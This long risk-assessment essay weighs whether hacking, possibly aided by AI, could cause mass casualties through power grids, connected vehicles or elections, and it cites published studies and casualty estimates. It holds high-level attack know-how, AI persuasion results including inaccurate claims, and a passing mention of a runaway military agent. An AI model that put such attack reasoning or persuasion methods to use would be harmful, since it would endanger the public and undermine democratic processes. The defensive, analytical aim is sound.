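An attacker might be able to bring down a power grid without breaking into a power company. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) proposed that someone who had hijacked enough internet-connected household appliances, such as water heaters, could switch them all on at once. The sudden surge would not follow the familiar demand patterns that grid operators plan for, and power companies could not secure their customers' appliances.

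The researchers simulated five variations of the attack. In one, a 30% jump in demand made every generator in a small model of the western US grid disconnect. This took about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters. In another, a 1% rise in demand on a model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak caused 263 lines to fail and cut off 86% of demand. That took about 210,000 air conditioners, or one for every 67 Polish households.

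The American figure of 90,000 air conditioners comes from a model grid far smaller than the real western grid. The study assumes that each air conditioner uses 1 kilowatt, so 90,000 of them use 90 megawatts. If that is 30% of demand, the model grid supplies only about 300 megawatts, enough for a medium-sized city. Peak demand on the real western grid is about 160,000 megawatts, so raising it by 30% would take about 48 million air conditioners or nearly 10 million water heaters.

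Soltan and colleagues also estimated how much demand an attacker could control across North America. If all 17.5 million homes with smart thermostats in 2018 had two air conditioners each, those air conditioners would draw 35,000 megawatts, or 7% of peak winter demand in the United States. To control that much, an attacker would have to hijack every thermostat. The Mirai malware of 2016 infected about 600,000 devices, and hijacking the same number of thermostats would give an attacker control of a quarter of one per cent of peak winter demand.

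In *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) tested the idea on a much larger model. It represented a real North American grid with more than 5,000 *buses*, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. They also simulated the grid's protections in detail, including load shedding. The attacks could split the grid into separate parts and force it to disconnect some customers, but the grid withstood a wide range of them without a total blackout.

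The rebuttal is convincing for the grid it modelled. Load shedding is designed to handle a sudden shortfall, whether a power station fails or a million water heaters switch on. It also switches off any hijacked appliances in the disconnected districts. But the Polish result depended on lines already close to their limits, and results from one robust grid don't show that all grids have enough spare capacity on hot afternoons.

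Grid operators can also reduce the risk by running their generators differently. In a follow-up study, Soltan and colleagues found that this could prevent line overloads from demand changes of up to 8% in a model of the New England grid, at an extra cost of 2% to 6%. An appliance attack might be more dangerous after a blackout than before one. Their simulations suggest that it could disrupt a restart, when the grid has few generators running and little inertia.

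### The cost of a regional blackout

*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, imagines a more direct attack. Hackers plant malware in the control rooms of power stations in the north-eastern United States and use it to physically damage 50 generators. The grid collapses, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. Some areas get power back within a day, but in others it takes weeks.

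The study estimated that the attack would cost the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. It projected more deaths as health and safety systems failed, but did not predict mass starvation. Lloyd's wrote the scenario to test whether insurers could survive it, and called it improbable but technologically possible. The scenario assumes that attackers can damage dozens of generators at different sites, which nobody has done.

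According to Snyder's blog post *Time To Get Prepared?*, the Centre for the Governance of AI has considered a milder case, in which 100 million people lose power for a week. This would cost about $100 billion, or $143 per person per day, and smaller attacks are more likely. At that rate, $10 trillion in losses would require a billion people to lose power for ten weeks. They would have to live in rich countries, because average output per person worldwide is only about $40 a day.

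Financial losses in the most extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario are therefore within a factor of ten of the threshold for a global catastrophe, but deaths would fall much further short of ten million.

### Deaths in real blackouts

| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Deaths | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | more than 50 million | up to 16 hours | at least 8 | under 0.2 |
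| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | about a day | about 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | about 10 million | up to 4 days | 246 | 25 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | 2,975 | 900 |

None of these blackouts was caused by a cyberattack, and the death counts are not strictly comparable. The Iberian figure includes only deaths that officials or the press linked to the power cut, such as those from candle fires and generator fumes. For New York, *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared total deaths with the number expected and found a 28% rise. This method also counts heart attacks and other deaths that nobody connected with the blackout at the time.

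In Texas, a winter storm disabled power stations when people needed heat. The grid operator cut off millions of homes to prevent a total collapse, which it later said had been less than five minutes away. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which reduced the fuel available to the grid. State officials counted 246 deaths, mostly from the cold. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700, based on excess deaths.

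The best evidence on long blackouts comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed households and found that they went an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 without water by the end of the year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months. Some of these deaths were due to the storm itself, blocked roads or damaged homes rather than the outages.

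Deaths in the table rise steeply with the length of the blackout, but perhaps only in proportion to it. New York and Puerto Rico both had about ten deaths per million people for each day without power, and Texas falls in the same range if the true toll lies between the two estimates. At that rate, ten million deaths would take a trillion person-days without power, the same as a four-month blackout of the entire world.

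These cases are few, and in each one people outside the area could send help. Puerto Rico received food, fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland. The death rate could rise much faster once food and clean water ran out, and no modern blackout has tested that.

### Months without power

A blackout can last for months if an attack destroys equipment that is hard to replace. The greatest worry is large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build them to order. In 2024 an advisory council to the US president reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for new ones.

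It is unclear whether hackers could destroy many transformers. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator using only commands sent over a network. Slowik (2019) argued in *CRASHOVERRIDE* that the hackers who attacked Kyiv in 2016 had also tried to disable protective devices, so that engineers would damage equipment when they switched the power back on. That part of the attack failed. The two cases suggest that the danger is real but that destroying equipment in the field is much harder than switching it off. The grid could also survive the loss of some transformers. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 at a Californian substation, but the power company avoided a major blackout by rerouting electricity.

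Russia has attacked Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones since 2022, but these attacks have not caused millions of deaths from cold or hunger. Ukraine has had help, though, including electricity and spare parts from its neighbours. On 1 December 2026 another attack cut power across Kyiv, and customers in eight regions were still without electricity the next morning. Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv electricity operator's website hacked amid widespread power outage* reports that hackers also took down the power company's website, but the missiles did far more damage.

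If no help came, water would probably fail before food. Treatment plants and pumps would stop when their generators ran out of fuel, and sewage could contaminate whatever people drank instead. Refrigerated food and medicines would spoil before other supplies ran out. Shops hold only a few days' stock, and lorries couldn't deliver more if petrol stations had no power.

Over a longer period, farms would also produce less. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) modelled a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. It listed cyberattacks among the possible causes, along with solar storms, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere and pandemics. The study was by researchers linked to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. David Denkenberger, who wrote the earlier paper with Turchin on worldwide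 hacking disasters, co-founded ALLFED.

In the first year, farmers ration their stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, and yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. After the stocks run out, yields are 35% to 48% lower than before the disaster. Losses reach 75% in parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia, while most African countries lose much less because their farms use less machinery and fertiliser.

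These losses are enormous, but they don't imply that half of humanity would starve. *Redefining Agricultural Yields* (Cassidy et al., 2013) reports that people eat only 55% of the world's crop calories directly, while 36% go to animals. If yields fell by 48% and people ate nearly everything that remained, they would get almost as many calories from crops as they eat directly now, though they would lose most meat and dairy. Moving the food would be the harder problem, since grain in Iowa can't feed New York without transport. ALLFED's model covers only yields, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would die from failed distribution. It also doesn't estimate how likely a cyberattack is to cause such a loss.

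A much more alarming claim is that a year-long blackout would kill up to 90% of Americans. It became prominent at a congressional hearing in 2008, when a congressman described a novel, *One Second After*, in which about that many die, and asked William Graham, who chaired a commission on electromagnetic attacks, whether this was realistic. Graham thought it was in the right range. He reasoned that the country had no experience of such a loss, but that a basically rural economy might support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time. He and a colleague repeated the 90% figure to Congress in 2017.

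This is a guess about how many people the land could feed without modern industry, and no model of deaths supports it. It assumes that nobody restores any power for a year and that other countries send almost no help. The ALLFED figures suggest that average crop yields would fall by far less than 90%, even after a global collapse. Puerto Rico's death rate was a thousand times lower, but that doesn't rule the claim out, because Puerto Rico never lost outside help. Food distribution could fail much more badly than farming, and nobody has a good estimate of how many people would die if it did.

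### What ten million deaths would require

The number of people an attacker would have to cut off to kill 10 million depends mostly on what share of them would die. If 1% died, a billion people would have to lose power for long enough to cause those deaths. If 10% died, the number falls to 100 million, about as many as in the Lloyd's blackout. At Graham's 90%, it would be only 11 million. The disagreement over mortality therefore matters more than any disagreement over how many power stations an AI could reach.

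A death rate of even 1% is more than ten times Puerto Rico's, and would probably require several failures together. The attack would have to black out many separately run grids at once, because otherwise undamaged regions would send food, fuel and engineers. It would have to destroy a lot of equipment, because engineers can usually restart an undamaged grid within days. Recovery would also have to fail for months, either because spare parts ran out or because the attackers kept returning, which Dubber and Lazar fear a runaway military agent would do. A war could create some of these conditions without hacking.

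The attacks of the past decade meet none of these conditions. AI is most likely to increase the number of grids an attacker can reach, because it reduces the need for specialists in each type of equipment. It might also help someone destroy more transformers, but it can't lengthen the wait for replacements.

Researchers could test whether AI can attack many grids at once by giving an agent access to the office networks of several realistic model utilities, each with different equipment and active defenders, and counting how many it blacks out without site-specific help. Blacking out most of them would be much stronger evidence than blacking out one. Engineers could separately test in a laboratory whether commands alone can destroy a large transformer while its protective devices are working, and publish the result without the method.

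Recovery is the easiest part to test safely. In 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA ran an exercise on Plum Island, New York, in which engineers had to restart a small blacked-out grid while hackers attacked it. A larger version could involve several power companies, with no working phone or internet connections and no help from neighbouring grids. If they restored power before local supplies of fuel and clean water ran out, mass death from hacking alone would look very unlikely. Repeated failure would make the case that hacking could cause a global catastrophe much stronger than it is now, provided the other tests also showed that AI could disable many grids and destroy their transformers.

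## Could hacked vehicles cause mass casualties?

A car at motorway speed can kill within seconds of losing its brakes, so an attacker who controlled enough moving cars could cause mass casualties without sustaining the attack for months. A blackout kills more slowly, as people run out of heat, clean water and medicine. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) calls preventing fleet-wide attacks the car industry's most important problem, and mentions that terrorists could use a hijacked fleet as a weapon.

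The danger depends on how many cars an attacker can reach at once and what the attacker can make them do. Researchers have repeatedly gained access to every connected car a company has sold in a country, but usually only to the locks and ignition. They have also taken over the brakes, but in tests on one car at a time.

### Three ways to reach many cars

A connected car has a mobile data link to its maker's servers. The owner's phone app uses the link to unlock the doors, and the maker uses it to collect data and install new software, which is called an *over-the-air update*. An attacker who broke into the servers could send the same commands as the app. They could also send a malicious update that changes what the car does. Or they could bypass the maker and exploit a flaw that every car of the same model shares.

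Attackers can reach cars through the maker's servers. *Hacking Kia*, by the security researcher Sam Curry, describes flaws found in June 2024 that let an attacker remotely control key functions of a Kia in about 30 seconds, using only its licence plate. That November, Curry and a colleague, Shubham Shah, found a flaw at Subaru. Curry's *Hacking Subaru* says an attacker could have used it to start, stop, unlock or track any of the company's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan.

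Early in 2026 the same two researchers got into the systems of two more carmakers, which they have not named. Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password* reports that both companies used the same supplier's login software and fixed the problem about two hours after hearing of it. The access did not extend to steering, brakes or acceleration while driving, according to Sada El-Balad's *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط*. An attacker with this access could commit theft and stalking on a large scale, but probably couldn't crash the cars.

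A growing share of vehicle software flaws are in phone apps, web services and cloud systems. Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) describes a Swedish study of 413 flaws reported between 2022 and 2024, which found that this share had nearly tripled in a decade.

**Over-the-air updates.** Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) is the closest thing to public evidence that someone could reach a whole fleet and interfere with driving. The security company's researchers started from a contractor's public website and reached the servers that manage all of one maker's connected cars. From there they could put altered software on a car's communications unit, which gave them a path to the engine and gearbox. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced a gear change or turned off the engine while the car was moving. It doesn't claim control of the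 brakes or steering, and it doesn't describe a test on many cars at once.

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. According to the journalist's account, quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015), at low speed the pair could kill the engine, brake suddenly or disable the brakes, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could steer it only in reverse. A year later they could jerk the wheel 180 degrees while the car was moving, but Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) notes that they used an unpatched car and that the attack would be extremely difficult in real conditions.

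The flaw led to a recall of 1.4 million vehicles, whose owners had to get the patch installed themselves. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), a filing with the American road safety regulator, the company had dealt with 38% of the vehicles by its October 2015 report, 68% by January 2016 and 99% by July 2017. The attack worked only through the network of one phone company, Sprint. CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) reports that Sprint blocked the route, which protected unpatched cars.

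Carmakers can still be slow to fix flaws. Volkswagen took 18 months to start fixing a Bluetooth flaw in hundreds of thousands of cars, according to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat*. An attacker would have to be close to the car to use the flaw, and the researchers showed control of the heating, wipers and sunroof, but not of the driving.

AI would probably help most with attacking several makers at once, since an attacker would have to study each maker's software. In a defensive experiment, Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues planted 47 flaws in nine pieces of vehicle control software (*CyberLLM*, 2026). Conventional analysis found 34% of them, and adding language models raised this to about 70%. The models could read the source code, which an outside attacker usually can't. But some flaws could affect several makers without extra work, because competing companies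 buy the same chips and, as in the 2026 case, the same login software.

### When robotaxis stop

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, and they depend on remote staff in situations their software can't handle. Two accidents have shown what happens when many of them stop at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 robotaxis in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that a backlog built up and stationary cars added to the congestion.

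The city later counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that people had to move about 60 cars by hand. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up the fire crew heading to the burning substation. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing a jam could mean freeing particular cars in the right order.

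The second failure happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic, and police blamed a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, traces the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. Several drivers rear-ended stationary robotaxis, and some passengers waited almost two hours on an elevated road. Baidu's Wuhan service was still suspended more than three months later.

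Nobody hacked either fleet, but the Wuhan failure suggests that an attacker might be able to stop cars just by cutting their connection, without controlling any of them. A cyberattack has already had a similar effect on cars with breath-test locks. daily.dev's *Connected Vehicle Cyberattack Exposes Hidden Risks* reports that in March 2026 hackers disrupted the servers of Intoxalock, which makes the locks, and hundreds of people in 46 US states could not start their cars, even if they were sober.

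### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) modelled a much larger stoppage. They first simulated a three-lane road on which each car adjusts its speed to the car in front and changes lane when that helps. After 100 simulated seconds, they stopped randomly selected cars.

Traffic often stopped completely instead of just slowing down. It stopped when frozen cars happened to line up across every lane, leaving no gap for anyone to get through. The researchers assumed that two frozen cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart. For a two-lane road of length L metres, with n frozen cars in each lane, the chance of a complete block is

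P = 1 − [1 − (14/L)(2 − 14/L)]^(n²)

The expression (14/L)(2 − 14/L) is the chance that a given pair of frozen cars, one in each lane, blocks the road, and n frozen cars per lane make n² pairs. On one kilometre of road, that chance is 2.8%. Six frozen cars per lane make 36 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 64%. With a third lane, three cars have to line up, and the study's general formula gives only about 15%.

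They then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan, closing streets at random with a probability that depended on each street's length and number of lanes, and checked which junctions drivers could still reach from one another. The network broke into separate pieces at about 13 frozen cars per kilometre of lane, which is about 10% of the cars that would fit on the streets, or 30% of those present in moderate traffic. Below 10 per kilometre of lane, nearly every hospital and fire station was still connected to the rest of the city. At 20, almost every street was blocked.

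Georgia Tech's press release, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), describes the result differently. It says that stalling 20% of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic, and that 10% would be enough to stop emergency vehicles getting through quickly.

Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that hacking all the vehicles made by any one of these companies at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of splitting New York City's road network, and that hacking those made by two would have a more than 95% chance. These estimates assume that an attacker could stop even cars with no internet connection, so they overstate what was possible in 2019. They become more accurate as older, unconnected cars leave the road.

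The formula looks sound, since it also fitted recorded positions of real American traffic, but the city model describes only the first moments after the attack, before people start to push cars aside, drive on pavements and walk to hospital. The study doesn't estimate deaths. A jam like this would kill some people who needed an ambulance, and it could be much worse during a fire or an evacuation, but it would not kill a large part of a city's population.

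### A limit on direct deaths

Crashing cars is deadlier than stopping them. The number of people an attacker could kill this way is roughly

deaths = N × c × m × k

where N is the number of connected vehicles, c the share whose brakes or steering the attacker can control, m the share that are moving, and k the average number of deaths per hijacked moving vehicle.

Robotaxi fleets are too small to kill anywhere near ten million people. Waymo has just over 4,000 cars, and Baidu has more than 1,000 in Wuhan, its largest market in China, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Tesla had 59 in June 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla robotaxis stall as Musk’s self-driving hype hits real-world traffic* (2026). Even in a fleet of 10,000, each car would have to kill 1,000 people. The man who drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice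 in 2016, in one of the deadliest such attacks, killed 86. If each of the 10,000 robotaxis killed that many, the total would be 860,000.

Ordinary connected cars far outnumber robotaxis. Vivek and colleagues counted over 40 million in the United States in 2019 and expected hundreds of millions more by 2023, so the table uses totals of 100 million and 500 million. A car driven for an hour a day is moving 4% of the time. The table uses 10% for ordinary cars, to represent a busy hour, and 100% for robotaxis. It also uses an assumed rate of one death for every ten hijacked moving vehicles, about 15 times the death rate in crashes that American police record.

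| Vehicles the attacker controls | Number moving | Deaths | Deaths per moving vehicle needed to reach ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 4,000 robotaxis | 4,000 | 400 | 2,500 |
| The 1.4 million in the Jeep recall | 140,000 | 14,000 | about 70 |
| A tenth of 100 million connected cars | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 |
| All of 100 million | 10 million | 1 million | 1 |
| All of 500 million | 50 million | 5 million | 0.2 |

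To kill ten million people, an attack on 100 million cars would have to cause one death for every ten cars. Only about a tenth of those cars would be moving at any time, so each moving car would have to kill one person on average, which is much harder to achieve. A million deaths would still be horrifying, and close to the number who die on the world's roads in an ordinary year.

An attacker could catch more cars by waiting for each one to reach a high speed. If 10% of cars are moving at any time and an average trip lasts half an hour, another 10% set out every half hour. If people kept driving for an hour before hearing the news, the attacker would catch 30% of all cars, and the deaths in the table would triple. For 500 million cars, that would be 15 million deaths, which is above the threshold.

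That result requires nearly every assumption to favor the attacker. The attacker would have to control the brakes or steering of every make of connected car in the world, and no public test has shown such control over even one whole fleet. Rush hour also comes at different times in different parts of the world, so a simultaneous attack could not catch peak traffic everywhere. Early crashes would block the roads, as in the Manhattan model, so later cars would be moving too slowly to kill many people. After the first hour, most people would refuse to drive, so the attacker could not repeat the attack. An attack on one large maker's cars, with perhaps tens of thousands of deaths, is easier to imagine, but it too would require far more control than researchers have demonstrated.

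### Separate networks and signed updates

The most important safeguard is to separate a car's driving controls from anything connected to the internet, so that someone who hacks the radio can't send commands to the brakes. Engineers have known this since the Jeep demonstration at the latest, but Chip.pl reports that poor separation is still a recurring problem a decade later. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) also recommends that a car's components check where each message came from.

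The maker can digitally sign its updates, and the car can verify the signature before installing them. An intruder on the server then can't install altered software without the maker's secret key. But signing doesn't help if the intruder steals the key or inserts malicious code before the maker signs the update.

UN Regulation 155, which took effect in 2021, requires carmakers to show that they manage hacking risks throughout a vehicle's life before they can get approval to sell it. A companion rule, Regulation 156, covers software updates. The European Union has applied Regulation 155 to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024, and Japan and South Korea also use it. The United States does not, because it lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, but companies that sell the same models in Europe must comply there. Cars built before the rules applied will stay on the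 road for years. Approval also depends largely on a company's processes, so it does not guarantee that a particular car has no serious flaw.

Other measures would limit the damage from a successful attack. Vivek and colleagues calculated that if a city's connected cars were divided among 20 separate communication networks, hacking one network would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city's roads into disconnected parts. China has drafted a mandatory standard that would require self-driving cars to cope safely without remote help when communications fail, something Baidu's cars did poorly in Wuhan.

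Regulators could test how well cars are protected now by hiring teams to attack current models. The teams would start with full control of the maker's servers, and regulators would publish in how many models the teams reached the brakes or steering. If the number were close to zero, the larger numbers in the table would no longer matter much.

### Lorries that won't start

Hijacking a robotaxi fleet or bringing a city's traffic to a halt would be a local disaster. Crashing one maker's cars could be a national disaster, or worse if the maker sells worldwide. An attack could do even more harm if it disabled vehicles for weeks, particularly the lorries that deliver food and fuel. Shops would run out of food within days, much as they would in a long blackout. The attackers would only need to stop engines from starting and block the makers from fixing them with remote software updates, which wouldn't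 require control of the brakes.

Causing a famine by disabling lorries would take an attack on many manufacturers, because otherwise the remaining lorries could carry the most urgent supplies. Older vehicles and trains would also keep running. Nobody has disabled more than a tiny fraction of a country's vehicles, and a fault that technicians could fix in an hour per lorry would not last long enough to do this.

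To cause $10 trillion in losses, an attack that disabled 500 million vehicles would have to cost an average of $20,000 per vehicle, slightly more than NotPetya cost per computer. If the attack disabled 100 million vehicles, the average would have to be $100,000. That is more than most cars are worth, so most of the loss would have to come from disruption to the businesses and people who depended on them. A simultaneous attack on the power grid would make the harm worse, because engineers need working vehicles to reach substations and bring in spare parts.

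## Could hacking and generated content subvert a political system?

An attacker could try to change who governs a country without damaging any equipment. They could break into computers to steal and publish a politician's private files, or to tamper with voter rolls, vote counts or the reporting of results. With little or no hacking, they could use AI to persuade voters one conversation at a time, or run an influence swarm that makes an unpopular view look popular.

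### Stolen emails

In the spring of 2016, Russian military intelligence officers broke into the computers of the Democratic National Committee and the email account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks, a site that publishes secret documents, released almost 20,000 of the committee's emails three days before the party's convention, and the committee's chairwoman resigned. WikiLeaks then released Podesta's emails in batches during the last month of the campaign. Clinton would have won the presidency if she had carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which she lost by a combined 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million.

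Nobody knows whether the leaks moved that many votes. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argued in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian interference probably decided the election, partly by changing what journalists covered. But the FBI also reopened an inquiry into Clinton's handling of official email in the final weeks, and researchers can't use polls to separate the two effects.

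A similar operation failed in France. On 5 May 2017, two days before the presidential run-off, hackers published about nine gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. A legal ban on campaigning began a few hours later, and the election commission asked journalists not to publish the contents. Macron's staff had also planted false documents in their own accounts, which made everything in the leak suspect. He won with 66% of the vote, so he might have won even after a much more damaging leak. In 2024 Iranian hackers offered several American news organisations files stolen from Donald Trump's campaign, but the editors declined to publish them.

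The success of a hack-and-leak operation therefore seems to depend more on what the files contain and how journalists treat them than on hacking skill. The Russians got into Podesta's account with a fake security warning, so AI that hacks better would remove only a small obstacle. AI may help more after the theft, because a model can quickly search thousands of emails for the most damaging ones and write forgeries in the same style. A campaign that admits some of the emails are real will struggle to convince people that others are fake.

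### Voter rolls, counts and results

Hackers have tried to break into the voter registration databases of all 50 American states and have succeeded in at least 20 over the last decade. These figures come from a plan by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026). An intruder who deleted voters or changed their addresses could cause long queues and disputes at polling stations, although officials with good records can reverse the changes. John Cohen, a former Homeland Security official quoted in CBN News' *Security Expert* (2026), worries more that hackers will use stolen voter data in a disinformation campaign.

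Changing the count is much harder where people vote on paper, because officials can check the machines without trusting any software. They draw ballots at random and count them by hand until the sample makes a wrong result very unlikely. Suppose the reported winner leads by a fraction m of the votes, and officials accept a 5% risk of confirming a wrong result. If the reported result is right, one common method requires them to count about

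2 ln(20) / m²

ballots. For a lead of 2 percentage points, that is about 15,000 ballots, whether a state has one million voters or ten million. For a lead of 0.2 points it is 1.5 million, so officials might as well recount everything. AI could help an attacker get into many more election offices, but it can't change paper in a locked room. Estonia, where about half of voters cast their ballots online in 2023, has to rely on cryptographic checks for those votes.

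An attacker could also falsify the announced result without changing any votes. During the 2014 attack on Ukraine's election commission, hackers planted a false result on the commission's website. Staff removed it shortly before it was due to appear, but Russian state television broadcast it anyway. The correct result stood because the commission still had the real votes.

Reporters found no sign that anyone hacked voting systems or altered counts in the November 2026 US midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. The most prominent technical failure was a ballot scanner fault in Westchester County, New York. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reports that some right-wing commentators called the fault a sign of fraud, but both candidates in the affected race told voters not to be deterred.

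Falsely claiming that a hack took place is much easier than carrying one out. Jason Kikta, a former US Cyber Command official, said in *US cyber team hasn’t been activated yet to protect midterm elections* (Lyngaas, 2026) that what Americans believe foreigners did is a bigger danger than what foreigners do. Governments can exploit such beliefs too. ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* reports that political appointees asked CISA in 2025 to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it, without telling the manufacturer about any flaws. Staff replied that they couldn't do it, and one former official feared that the appointees wanted a reason to reject results they disliked. Hacking-capable AI would make flaws in voting machines far easier to find. A losing candidate could present a flaw as proof of hacking, even though its existence doesn't show that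 anyone used it.

### AI that argues with voters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion, in which 19 language models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved them 9.4 points towards its side, relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points overall, and would move those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

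Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Supplying many factual claims was the most effective approach, but 30% of the claims in the most persuasive versions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The team also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. With its help, a small open-weight model became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker with modest resources could therefore avoid using a leading company's model and being limited by its safeguards.

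*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in real elections and found larger effects than those of typical video advertisements. In the American part, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at about 10 points among voters who had favoured the other side. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a hidden campaign might work better or worse. The chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu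 and Nai, 2025).

AI now persuades better than skilled people do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person.

Most of the effect wears off. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained. When the debating team contacted its participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

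Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with an AI made people up to 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An attacker might therefore gain more by getting sympathetic people to vote than by converting opponents. Signing a petition takes less effort than voting, though, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

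### From a conversation to a margin of victory

These experiments paid people to talk to the AI, but an attacker would have to attract voters' attention. If r is the share of voters who have the conversation, and e the share of those people who switch from one candidate to the other as a result, then

change in the margin = 2 × r × e

The factor of 2 is there because each switched vote takes one from one candidate and gives it to the other. The table shows how many voters an AI would have to reach to overturn a lead of 2 percentage points, under the generous assumption that moving opinion on an issue by one point switches one vote in every hundred conversations.

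| When the researchers measured the effect | Votes switched per 100 conversations | Share of voters the AI must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, debating study | 12.9 | 8% |
| Immediately, *Science* study | 9.4 | 11% |
| After five weeks, Chen and colleagues | 5 | 20% |
| After five to ten months, debating study | 1.9 | 53% |

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested how many people would respond to an ordinary advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 to talk to their chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the chatbot shifted support by 5 points among those 73, the margin among everyone who saw the advertisement would change by 0.09 points, less than a twentieth of what the attacker needs.

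A very close election is more vulnerable. Reversing the 2016 result would have required about 39,000 people in the three decisive states to switch. At 5 switches per 100 conversations, that takes 780,000 conversations, which would cost only $2 million to $3 million at the prices Chen and colleagues paid. Getting enough voters to take part would have been a bigger obstacle than money. If every voter in those states had seen the advertisement Chen and colleagues used, it would have produced only about 123,000 conversations, a sixth of the number needed.

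Even this may be too favourable to the attacker. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to a real advertisement, and the median answer was 14%. If the effect of chatbots shrank as much, the attacker would need 5.6 million conversations, reaching 40% of the voters in the three states.

### Accounts that pretend to agree

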